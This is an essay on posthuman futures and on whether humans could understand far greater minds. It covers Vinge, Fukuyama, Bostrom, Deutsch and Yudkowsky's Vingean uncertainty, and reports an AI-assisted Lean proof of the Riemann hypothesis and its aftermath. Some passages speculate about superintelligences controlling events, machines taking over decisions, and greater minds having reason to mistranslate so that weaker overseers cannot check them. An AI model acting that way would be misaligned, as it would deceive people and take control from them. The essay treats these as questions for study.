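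In Vinge's best case, humans become their own successors, and knowing where they came from tempers any injustice. People who choose to remain unaltered are treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Lives could last as long as the universe. But after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would start to resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that did grow might feel little for the person it had once been. Minds could also copy and merge parts of themselves, which would fulfil the dream of truly knowing one another but also reminded Vinge of his worst case.

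Vinge concludes that the era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argues that this frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that can exchange only a little information, and that the new minds would be nothing like that.

At most, part of morality depends on minds being separate and unchanging. If a thousand people merged into one mind, it is hard to see how to decide whether it gets one vote or a thousand, whether it must keep a promise that one of them made, or whether anybody has died, because these questions assume separate people. But if the merged mind is in agony, that is bad, and we can say so without deciding how many people it counts as. Human minds already change, and people can still judge a life in which someone changes a great deal.

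The argument also doesn't apply to unaltered humans, who would remain separate individuals. One could still ask whether they were alive, well fed and free. Vinge himself uses such ordinary standards when he calls extinction bad and hopes for kind treatment. He also thinks that some ethical ideas would still apply, including a rule he remembers as Good's, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends didn't believe in it, since it is hard to say what the superiors would gain.

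### Whether altered people could be equals

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that a future could be terrible even if everyone in it were content. He finds *Brave New World* more challenging than *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for this reason. Anyone can see what is wrong in Orwell's novel, where the state uses a man's terror of rats to make him betray his lover. In Huxley's world, nobody is hurt and everyone gets what they want, but people no longer struggle, form families or make difficult moral choices, and their rulers have bred them into castes.

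Fukuyama thinks biotechnology could bring about a "posthuman" stage of history by altering human nature. He argues that people's basic ideas of right and wrong rest on human nature and religion, and that political equality depends on people sharing that nature despite their individual differences. If rich parents could buy greater intelligence for all their descendants, people might no longer share one nature. Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama asks what would happen to political rights once it became possible to breed some people with saddles and others with boots and spurs. He proposes that governments regulate the technology, by international agreement if necessary.

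Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that the people in Huxley's *Brave New World* are not posthuman. Their bodies are ordinary, and the state has deliberately stunted most of their minds, which is the opposite of enhancement. He argues that posthumans could have dignity in two senses: moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, and a kind of excellence that some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why respecting posthumans should leave less respect for anyone else, since Western societies have already enlarged the group with full moral status to include women, non-white people and men without property. He also doesn't expect the enhanced to enslave everyone else, since the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10% but don't.

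Bostrom makes a good case that posthumans could have dignity, but Fukuyama also worries about what would happen to people who weren't enhanced. The historical examples are less helpful on this point, because campaigners for women's votes could show that women were as capable of voting as men, whereas enhancement might create a real and very large gap in ability. Bostrom's better evidence is that modern societies protect many people with diminished mental capacities.

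Such people don't always have a say, however. In Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama notes that children can't vote and that people with severe Alzheimer's disease can't make independent decisions, although both have other rights. Unaltered humans could end up in the same position, with enhanced people as guardians who respected them, looked after them and made the decisions. They would keep their dignity in the sense of moral status but lose control. Machines could take over decisions in a similar way. Fukuyama told Walker that the big issue with AI will be whether to give machines the power to make life-and-death decisions, and he suspects that people probably will.

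### A worthless future with no villain

A posthuman era could also turn out badly without anyone being oppressed. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that people learn to copy their minds onto computers. These copies, called uploads, can hire specialised modules instead of having skills themselves. An upload might hire one module to do its accounts so that it doesn't need to know arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and a third to manage its life in line with its goals. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

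Society may eventually become a network of modules far richer and cleverer than any present society, but with no conscious beings. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society because "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". In another version, the workers are still conscious, but competition has eliminated friendship, music and play, leaving them with endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

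Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population could grow very quickly. If every upload made one copy of itself a day, a single upload would become more than a million in twenty days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run. Those that spent time on anything but work would be at a disadvantage.

No one in these stories means any harm. Each purchase makes sense to the upload that makes it, and if one upload refused to buy, the others would keep buying. The outcome depends on consciousness and enjoyment costing more than they contribute, and Bostrom writes that there is no strong reason to assume this either way. He wants only to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to keep producing things of value.

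If the danger is real, he thinks the only remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, whereas a single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. But a singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so it could lead to something like Orwell's world, with no rival state left to oppose it, or to another kind of posthuman era.

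### Welfare and control

The grid below sorts these futures by how well people live and who controls events. Only futures in the last column can be posthuman eras, but two of those don't qualify because they have no superhuman minds.

| | People share control | A few people have control | No people have control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People live well** | Enhanced people who run their own affairs | *Brave New World*, as its inhabitants see it | The Culture; unaltered people in Vinge's best case; *The Machine Stops* before the breakdown (no superhuman minds) |
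| **People live badly or die out** | None of these works | *Nineteen Eighty-Four*; *Brave New World*, as Huxley saw it; the slavery that *Dune* recalls; Fukuyama's riders and ridden | Vinge's worst case; Bostrom's uploads; *R.U.R.* and *The Machine Stops* at the end (no superhuman minds) |
| **Hard to rate** | None of these works | None of these works | Merged minds in Vinge's best case |

The Culture's place in the table is debatable because its citizens vote. It belongs in the last column if the Minds could ignore a vote and nobody could stop them, but further left if votes bind the Minds. *Brave New World* appears twice because its people are content but Huxley thought they shouldn't be.

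In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live comfortably while the Machine works and can do nothing when it fails. Their lives get much worse, but they control as little as they did before. The citizens of Iain M. Banks's Culture are safer, because the Minds, the AIs that run their society, can repair themselves and wish people well. If the Minds stopped wishing them well, the citizens would be as helpless as Forster's characters.

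## Whether people could understand far greater minds

Vinge thought that people would be unable to understand a posthuman era, however well or badly it treated them. He never set out the argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. In the posthuman era, superhuman minds drive events.
2. Human minds cannot model superhuman minds.
3. To understand or foresee a period, people must be able to model whatever drives its events.
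4. So people can neither understand nor foresee the posthuman era.

A posthuman era is by definition one in which superhuman minds drive events, so the dispute is about whether people could model those minds. Modelling a mind might mean predicting each thing it does, predicting what its actions will lead to, following its reasons once it explains them, or imagining what it is like to be that mind. People can often do one of these without the others. For example, a patient may correctly predict that an operation will help without being able to follow the surgeon's reasoning.

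Understanding something doesn't guarantee being able to predict it, either. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball machine. Each time the ball hits a disk, any error in its estimated position grows about fivefold, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Physicists understand bouncing balls very well, but neither they nor a superintelligence could predict where the ball will go after that. Greater minds would also be unable to predict some of what people couldn't predict about a posthuman era.

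### The story nobody could write

Vinge's "opaque wall" began as a problem in writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. *Vingean uncertainty*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took this to mean that extrapolation breaks down once a writer has to deal with intelligence greater than their own.

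Campbell had a point about fiction, because a novelist has to decide what a character says and does, and anyone who could work that out for a far cleverer mind would have to be about as clever. Forecasters have an easier job, because they may only need to know whether such a mind would get what it wants.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, as in his story of the prisoner with slow-thinking captors. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind from a human one. He found it hard to say precisely how, but he expected that, besides copying and merging, such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought the strong kind was a better guide to the posthuman era.

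People could follow any single thought of a weakly superhuman mind, since it thinks as they do, but it would have too many thoughts for them to follow them all. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one does about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. Vinge guessed that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but by then it would have done tens of thousands of years of thinking.

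Vinge illustrates that speed isn't everything by imagining a dog's mind run very fast and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it wouldn't, although he adds that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. The example makes it plausible that a mind can lack something that no amount of time will supply, but it doesn't show that humans lack anything of this sort. There may be a step above people as large as the one from dogs to people, or the step from dogs to people may be the only one of its kind.

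### Whether the human mind has fixed limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) argues that human understanding has fixed limits. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never reach it. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be an exception. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, while observing the brain shows us only matter arranged in space. He concludes that neither method can lead us to the property that connects the brain to consciousness. He thinks this property is entirely natural and that a different sort of mind might understand it easily.

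Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to represent the true theory at all, or they might be able to state it but never feel that they grasp it. They argue that McGinn wants to establish the first but only gives reasons to expect the second. Physicists can write down quantum mechanics, test it and use it to build devices, for example, although many of them find it impossible to picture. People might similarly have an accurate theory of a far greater mind that never made intuitive sense to them.

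Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, that isn't enough to support Vinge's argument. Anaesthetists have no agreed theory of how brains produce consciousness, but they can reliably remove it and bring it back. Closure would make a posthuman era incomprehensible only if the things people could never grasp were central to what the greater minds were doing.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be unknowable in principle. This is a stronger claim than Roden's, which was only that there is no reason to think posthumans would be. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. People with pencil and paper can carry out the same steps, so they are universal in at least this sense. Deutsch thinks people are similarly universal in what they can explain, and he calls them "universal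 explainers". If he is right, a superintelligence could be faster than us and remember more, but it would not have a higher kind of understanding, and we could eventually understand any explanation it found.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to explaining. A person who knew no Chinese could, with enough time, work through by hand every step of a program that translates Chinese without understanding a word. Someone could likewise work through every step of a superintelligence's thinking without knowing what it was thinking about. Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that the ability to explain is also all or nothing. The history of science gives this some support, since people have come to understand stars and atoms with brains that evolved for other purposes. But a mind with fixed limits could have the same record of success if it had not yet reached them.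 I don't think anyone has a decisive argument on this question, but a dog is at least a poor model of people beside greater minds, because a dog can't follow written instructions at all.

### Limits of time and memory

Even if Deutsch is right, people would still have limited time and memory. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for fifty years would read about 2.2 billion words. If the shortest complete explanation of some machine were ten billion words long, nobody could read it in a lifetime. Five people could share the reading, but none of them would have read all of it.

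Complex systems often have useful short summaries. For example, engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. But some designs may have no useful summary, and greater minds would have little reason to avoid them.

Greater minds would also keep producing new work while people studied the old, so people could fall behind even if every discovery was well within their abilities. If each year's discoveries took people ten years to learn, then after ten years they would have ninety years of study left, and the backlog would keep growing.

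Deutsch argues that technology can remove limits of this kind by giving people more memory and speed. This might well work for those who accept it, but it would not help those who stayed as they were, and anyone with enough extra memory and speed to keep up would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition. In a 1998 mailing-list post, Vinge similarly allowed that augmented participants might cope easily with the change. He doubted, though, that they would simply be the same people with better brains, much as it would be odd to describe a child as an enhanced embryo.

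### The objections of Vinge's critics

The post was part of a debate that the economist Robin Hanson had organised to test Vinge's idea. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that machines could match humans at all. Vinge noticed that the critics in this debate more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

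Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish because it assumes that creatures stand on a single scale of intelligence and that none of them can understand anything much more intelligent than itself. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything. Since people can think abstractly and have general language and several sciences of mind, they should be able to understand a good deal about minds that surpass their own. Groups of people also manage systems that are too complex for any one member. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point beyond which they can foresee nothing.

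Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He could now imagine a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's but drew on vast unconscious processing, and so would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind would be less alien than a strongly superhuman one, though it might not explain itself much better, since people also find it hard to explain a good hunch.

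In another post to the list, Finney (1998) argued that even the comparison with insects is not so discouraging. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is often right. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. If insects can get by with such crude models, people might also correctly predict a few simple things about minds they could never fully understand. However, insects acquired their models over many generations in which those with worse models died. The dodo also had a crude model of large animals, and it gave the bird no reason to fear sailors. People would have to get their first model of a superintelligence roughly right, without generations of trial and error.

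Other critics looked for limits on any mind, however alien. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed to the laws of nature. Sending signals faster than light is very likely impossible, and quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown quantum states. Physicists proved this second limit only in 1982, using principles known since the 1920s, so people may be able to work out further limits on future technology without new physics. Vinge agreed that some clear goals would remain unattainable.

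Bostrom thought people could also predict a lot from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, because unless they made a serious mistake, it would share those values and have the power to act on them. He noticed that if the strong claim were true and nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another. Vinge himself encouraged people to choose good starting conditions, which would be pointless if they couldn't foresee anything about the results.

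### What competition would select for

The most general of these arguments comes from economics and natural selection. If many independent minds compete for energy and materials, and some use what they get to make more minds like themselves, those that do this most successfully will end up with most of the resources, whatever they think about. For example, if two lineages start with equal resources and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%, the faster one will hold over 99% of their combined resources after 500 years. An observer could predict this without understanding what either lineage thinks.

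Bostrom's story of uploads who gradually outsource their own minds is a forecast of this kind. It also shows how coarse such forecasts are, because it leaves open whether competition would remove consciousness, which is what we would most want to know.

The argument also depends on competition. A mind with no rivals could spend its resources as it liked, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent agents. In the same debate, Yudkowsky asked whether superhuman agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources. If they had neither, selection would have little effect.

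Hanson later wrote a longer essay on the economics of the singularity. He quotes Vinge's verdict that this approach produces "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", although some weirdness still gets into the later part of the essay. That seems about right to me. Economics can help estimate how fast an economy of such minds might grow, but it helps much less with understanding what living in it would be like.

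### Predicting the result but not the moves

These critics mostly tried to predict what greater minds would bring about and said little about what such minds would do next. Yudkowsky uses chess to explain why outcomes can be easier to predict than individual actions. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program must give up predicting its exact moves without a machine's help. But Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they could be fairly confident about how most games would end.

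The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, makes this precise. It counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated D points below their opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

If the gap is 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.01. That is about one point in a hundred games, perhaps from two draws. Anyone can work this out from the two ratings without being able to guess any of the stronger player's moves. If the gap is 200 points, the expected score is 0.24, and the result is much less certain. A wider gap therefore makes the result easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to predict.

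Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", and he shows how odd it is with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably stronger than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

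You can therefore know something important about a mind that isn't included in your predictions of its individual acts. This seriously weakens the premise that people can foresee a period only if they can model whatever drives it, at least if modelling means predicting each act.

But predicting results in this way requires knowing what someone wants and how capable they are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city. In chess, the rules define winning. People facing a superintelligence would need some other way to find out what it wanted, which would matter far more than being able to follow its thinking.

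People could learn something about a far greater mind from what it did. Yudkowsky suggests that if we found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, we might guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. This would be some help, but a machine might need a lot of electricity whether it was built to look after people or to get rid of them.

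People who knew a superintelligence's goal would also still know little about what it would do to reach it. A chess spectator who cares only about the result can ignore the moves, because only pieces are lost. But a passenger who is sure of reaching the airport still cares whether the driver runs red lights. People in a posthuman era would be in the passenger's position. If they knew only that a superintelligence would end some disease, they would not know what it might do to them or their surroundings in the process.

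Real life, unlike chess, has no list of legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do but knows that it won't upset the board. Nobody could be so sure about a mind that acts in the world. It might use facts that people hadn't discovered, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand running river water over a surface, but wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner.

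But Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody explains the sketch or switches the machine on. A patient teacher could presumably explain the main idea to an intelligent person of the eleventh century, who lacks some physics but has the same kind of brain we do. How much people understood in a posthuman era would therefore depend partly on whether greater minds explained things to them.

### Science as interpretation

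Ted Chiang's very short story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* (Chiang 2000), describes what might happen if the explanations were poor. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has not received a report of original research for 25 years. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, Chiang renamed the story "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection.

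The discoveries now come from "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. Metahumans share their findings by digital neural transfer, directly from mind to mind, and ordinary brains can't receive it. Journals print translations into human language, but these puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists have given up. The rest have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of other people's work:

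- Some study the translated papers. Experiments have recently confirmed one scientist's reading of ten-year-old publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility.
- Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them, with no intention of making rival products.
- A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a collider under the Gobi Desert. Their portable neutrino detector is itself a metahuman device, and they don't know how it works.

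The editorial's imaginary author admits that some people think this interpretive work is a waste of time, like trying to invent bronze when steel tools are readily available. The author replies that humans are not competing with metahumans, and that interpretation still adds to human knowledge. Human researchers might also notice applications that metahumans would overlook, such as a treatment that let existing people gradually become metahumans. Metahumans might never think of looking for one because they already have the advantages it would give.

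The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that science will go this way, but it describes a possibility that Vinge's wall leaves out. Chiang's scientists understand some of what the metahumans have found, and they can test their understanding. They are ten years late, have to rely on bad translations, and will probably never discover anything first. Much of their difficulty comes from being unable to receive neural transfer, and their progress, though slow, suggests that at least some metahuman science is within their reach.

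The humans in the story also live in unusually favorable conditions. The metahumans seem to wish them no harm, the economy provides plenty for everyone, and nobody has a reason to mistranslate on purpose. If greater minds did have such a reason, people would need to judge explanations they could barely follow, which raises the separate question of whether a weaker mind can check a stronger one.

### A weaker claim

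By 1998, Vinge had softened his claim, writing that superhuman intelligence would lead to "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found this hard to object to, but complained that by "singularity" Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans.

Unenhanced people could not predict in detail what far greater minds would do. They could probably understand much of it afterwards if those minds explained it honestly and well, but they would understand a shrinking share of events, often too late to act. They could foresee the broad results only as far as they knew what the greater minds wanted, or knew that physical laws or competition left those minds little choice.

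This is still a big change from the past. When engineers built the first jet airliners, no one person understood every part, but each part had somebody who understood it. In a posthuman era, there could be important technology that no human yet understood even in part, although people could in principle come to understand it. The stronger claim is that people could never understand such minds, no matter how much time they had or how good the explanations were. That claim rests mostly on comparisons with animals that cannot ask for an explanation.

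## How well people understand the technology they have

People already live with a great deal of technology that they understand only partly. To compare this with what Vinge predicted, it helps to separate several grades of understanding, because someone can have one without having the next. A refrigerator will do as an example:

- **Using it.** The owner can set the dial and keep food cold.
- **Predicting it.** After a few years, the owner also knows that lettuce freezes at the back of the top shelf and that the motor runs more in summer.
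- **Explaining its parts.** A repairer can say what the compressor, the coils and the thermostat each do, and can tell which of them has failed.
- **Explaining why the whole works.** An engineer can explain how a fluid that evaporates inside the cabinet and condenses outside it carries heat from a cold place to a warm one. The engineer can therefore say that leaving the door open will warm the kitchen, without having tried it.
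- **Sharing the knowledge.** Nobody knows everything involved in making a refrigerator, from smelting the copper to programming the chip in the thermostat, but for each step there is somebody who does.

Shared knowledge can have gaps. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could soon predict its effects fairly well. But nobody could explain why it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever.

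People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one worked. People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to do this. Asking people whether they understand a technology is therefore a weak way to find out.

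### How old the problem is

In his lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), the sociologist Max Weber remarked that someone who rides a tram usually has no idea what makes it move, and doesn't need to know. Weber thought that modern people know less about their tools than members of simpler societies know about theirs, but believe they could find out whenever they wanted to. This belief was largely true of trams, because a passenger could ask an engineer.

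The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined this kind of ignorance precisely in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that matter for judging its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to ever know all those steps. Humphreys was thinking of simulations such as climate models. If a computer carries out a billion steps in one second, a person checking one step per second would need more than thirty years to check them all.

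By this definition, a refrigerator is opaque to its owner but perhaps not to its designer. Because a single missing step is enough to make a machine opaque, nearly every machine is opaque to nearly everyone. Opacity alone is therefore no reason for alarm. It matters more whether anyone knows the missing steps, and whether people could learn them if they tried.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that this sort of ignorance had become a political problem. He wrote that people in technological societies can't explain many of the human-made things they encounter every day or understand how it all fits together, so they have to take a great deal on faith. He included experts, who are laypeople outside their own fields. One of his remedies was to take technologies apart or disconnect them for a while to learn what they do and how much people depend on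 them. He called this a form of Luddism, after the English workers who broke machines.

People have also long used things that nobody understood. Brewers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive, and breeders shaped dogs without knowing any genetics. In these cases, the part that nobody understood came from nature. When Winner was writing, nearly every component that people had designed still had a human specialist who understood it. By late 2026, AI was writing large programs and long mathematical arguments, so an artificial thing could contain parts designed for reasons no human had ever known. AI was also producing this work faster than people could study it.

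### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers an unusually clean example, because computers can settle whether a proof is correct and leave open how well anyone understands it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ⋯

Leonhard Euler discovered that the zeta function, a sum over the positive whole numbers, is also a product with one factor for each prime number, so facts about the function reveal facts about the primes. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a site that an AI model wrote at Dunn's request, explains this with interactive pictures. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part is ½.

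If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the primes can't stray far from their expected distribution. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis would keep the error of a standard formula for the number of primes up to x below √x · ln(x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof had no accompanying paper and consisted of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, written in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they would otherwise do by hand.

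A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they had established:

1. **The statement is the right one.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. A computer can't do this part alone, because someone has to judge whether a line of code means what Riemann meant.
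2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
3. **The code proves that statement** and not some similar-looking one. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so no malicious code hidden in the original could interfere with them. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that set theory itself is sound.

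Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. A person who read a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to read it.

Certification therefore established the hypothesis about as firmly as people have established anything in mathematics. Mathematicians could use the result immediately. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 method for testing whether a number is prime was guaranteed to always work only if a generalized form of the hypothesis was true, and Alpöge and Claude proved that form. But none of the four criteria requires that anyone be able to follow the argument, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by saying they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

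### What mathematicians understood

Alpöge understood the plan. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had found a new way to prove a related result about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a repeated zero as many times as it repeats. So if you can build a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at every solution, repeated at least m times, there are at most d/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each of these zeros repeats at least ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

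Carrying this idea over to the primes was difficult because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof gets the effect of repetition from a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge had steered the work towards this approach, but he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He relied on Claude's summaries for some of the steps. He could explain the aim of the argument and some of its parts, but he couldn't yet explain why the whole proof worked.

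Others started from the code. Rubinstein (2026) posted a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the day after the release and extended it to 265 pages the next day, with help from three AI systems. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in more familiar terms, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code has no such gap, so the thirteen hypotheses are a fair measure of how much a human reader still had to rely on the machine.

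Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that this cut its length by 99.6%. At a line every five seconds, it would take about two weeks to read. The rewritten proof also passed all the checks. Rubinstein also lists a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times the length of the compact one, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow.

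The cut shows that nearly all of the proof's original length was unnecessary. It also shows that the proof had a useful summary, though someone who looked at the 17 million lines less than a week earlier might have concluded that it had none. It doesn't show that anyone understood the argument better, since Claude did much of the work.

Popular accounts sometimes made the situation sound more hopeless than it was. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) called the proof basically incomprehensible, though it also reported that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version would take 250,000 pages, and that the real figure was about 60,000. The article appeared eight days after the release. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) pointed out that mathematicians usually take months just to check a proof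 of this importance. By 1 December, hundreds of them were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths).

The slowness was normal, but the order of events was not. Experts usually become convinced that a long proof is correct by understanding at least part of it. Here they were certain after one day and only then began trying to understand the proof. They don't need to finish, because the theorem is just as usable if they give up.

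### Why a correct proof may not be enough

The geometer William Thurston had argued that mathematics aims at more than this kind of certainty. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do so. He discussed the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

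Thurston also had evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers, but he wrote them up in a formal style that few could learn from. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and some advised others not to enter it, saying that he was solving its remaining problems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and many people were able to build on his work. These are only one mathematician's recollections, but they make it plausible that correct results can damage a field if nobody learns from them. AI could cause this kind of damage on a much larger scale.

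De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight, so they deny that the Riemann hypothesis has one. This definition seems a poor way to make a good point. They describe ordinary published proofs as often full of gaps and small mistakes, which suggests that Lean's standard of correctness is much higher than the usual one. The hypothesis is true whatever we call the 17 million lines, and we can say so and still agree with Thurston that the more valuable part of the work remains to be done.

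Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians have rewarded new proofs partly because anyone who found one had presumably understood something, and that with AI this no longer holds. He proposes that universities give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they have for proofs of open problems.

People have explained at least one important AI proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis which says that the zeta function has no zeros in some strip next to the line where the real part is 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked the argument by 19 October. The magazine contrasted this with other recent AI proofs, so it was still unusual at that point for people to understand one.

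### Asking authors to explain their own work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, which would defeat one purpose of a conference. The new rules limit each author to five submissions, put authors' names on their papers and make every submission public. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose how.

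Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

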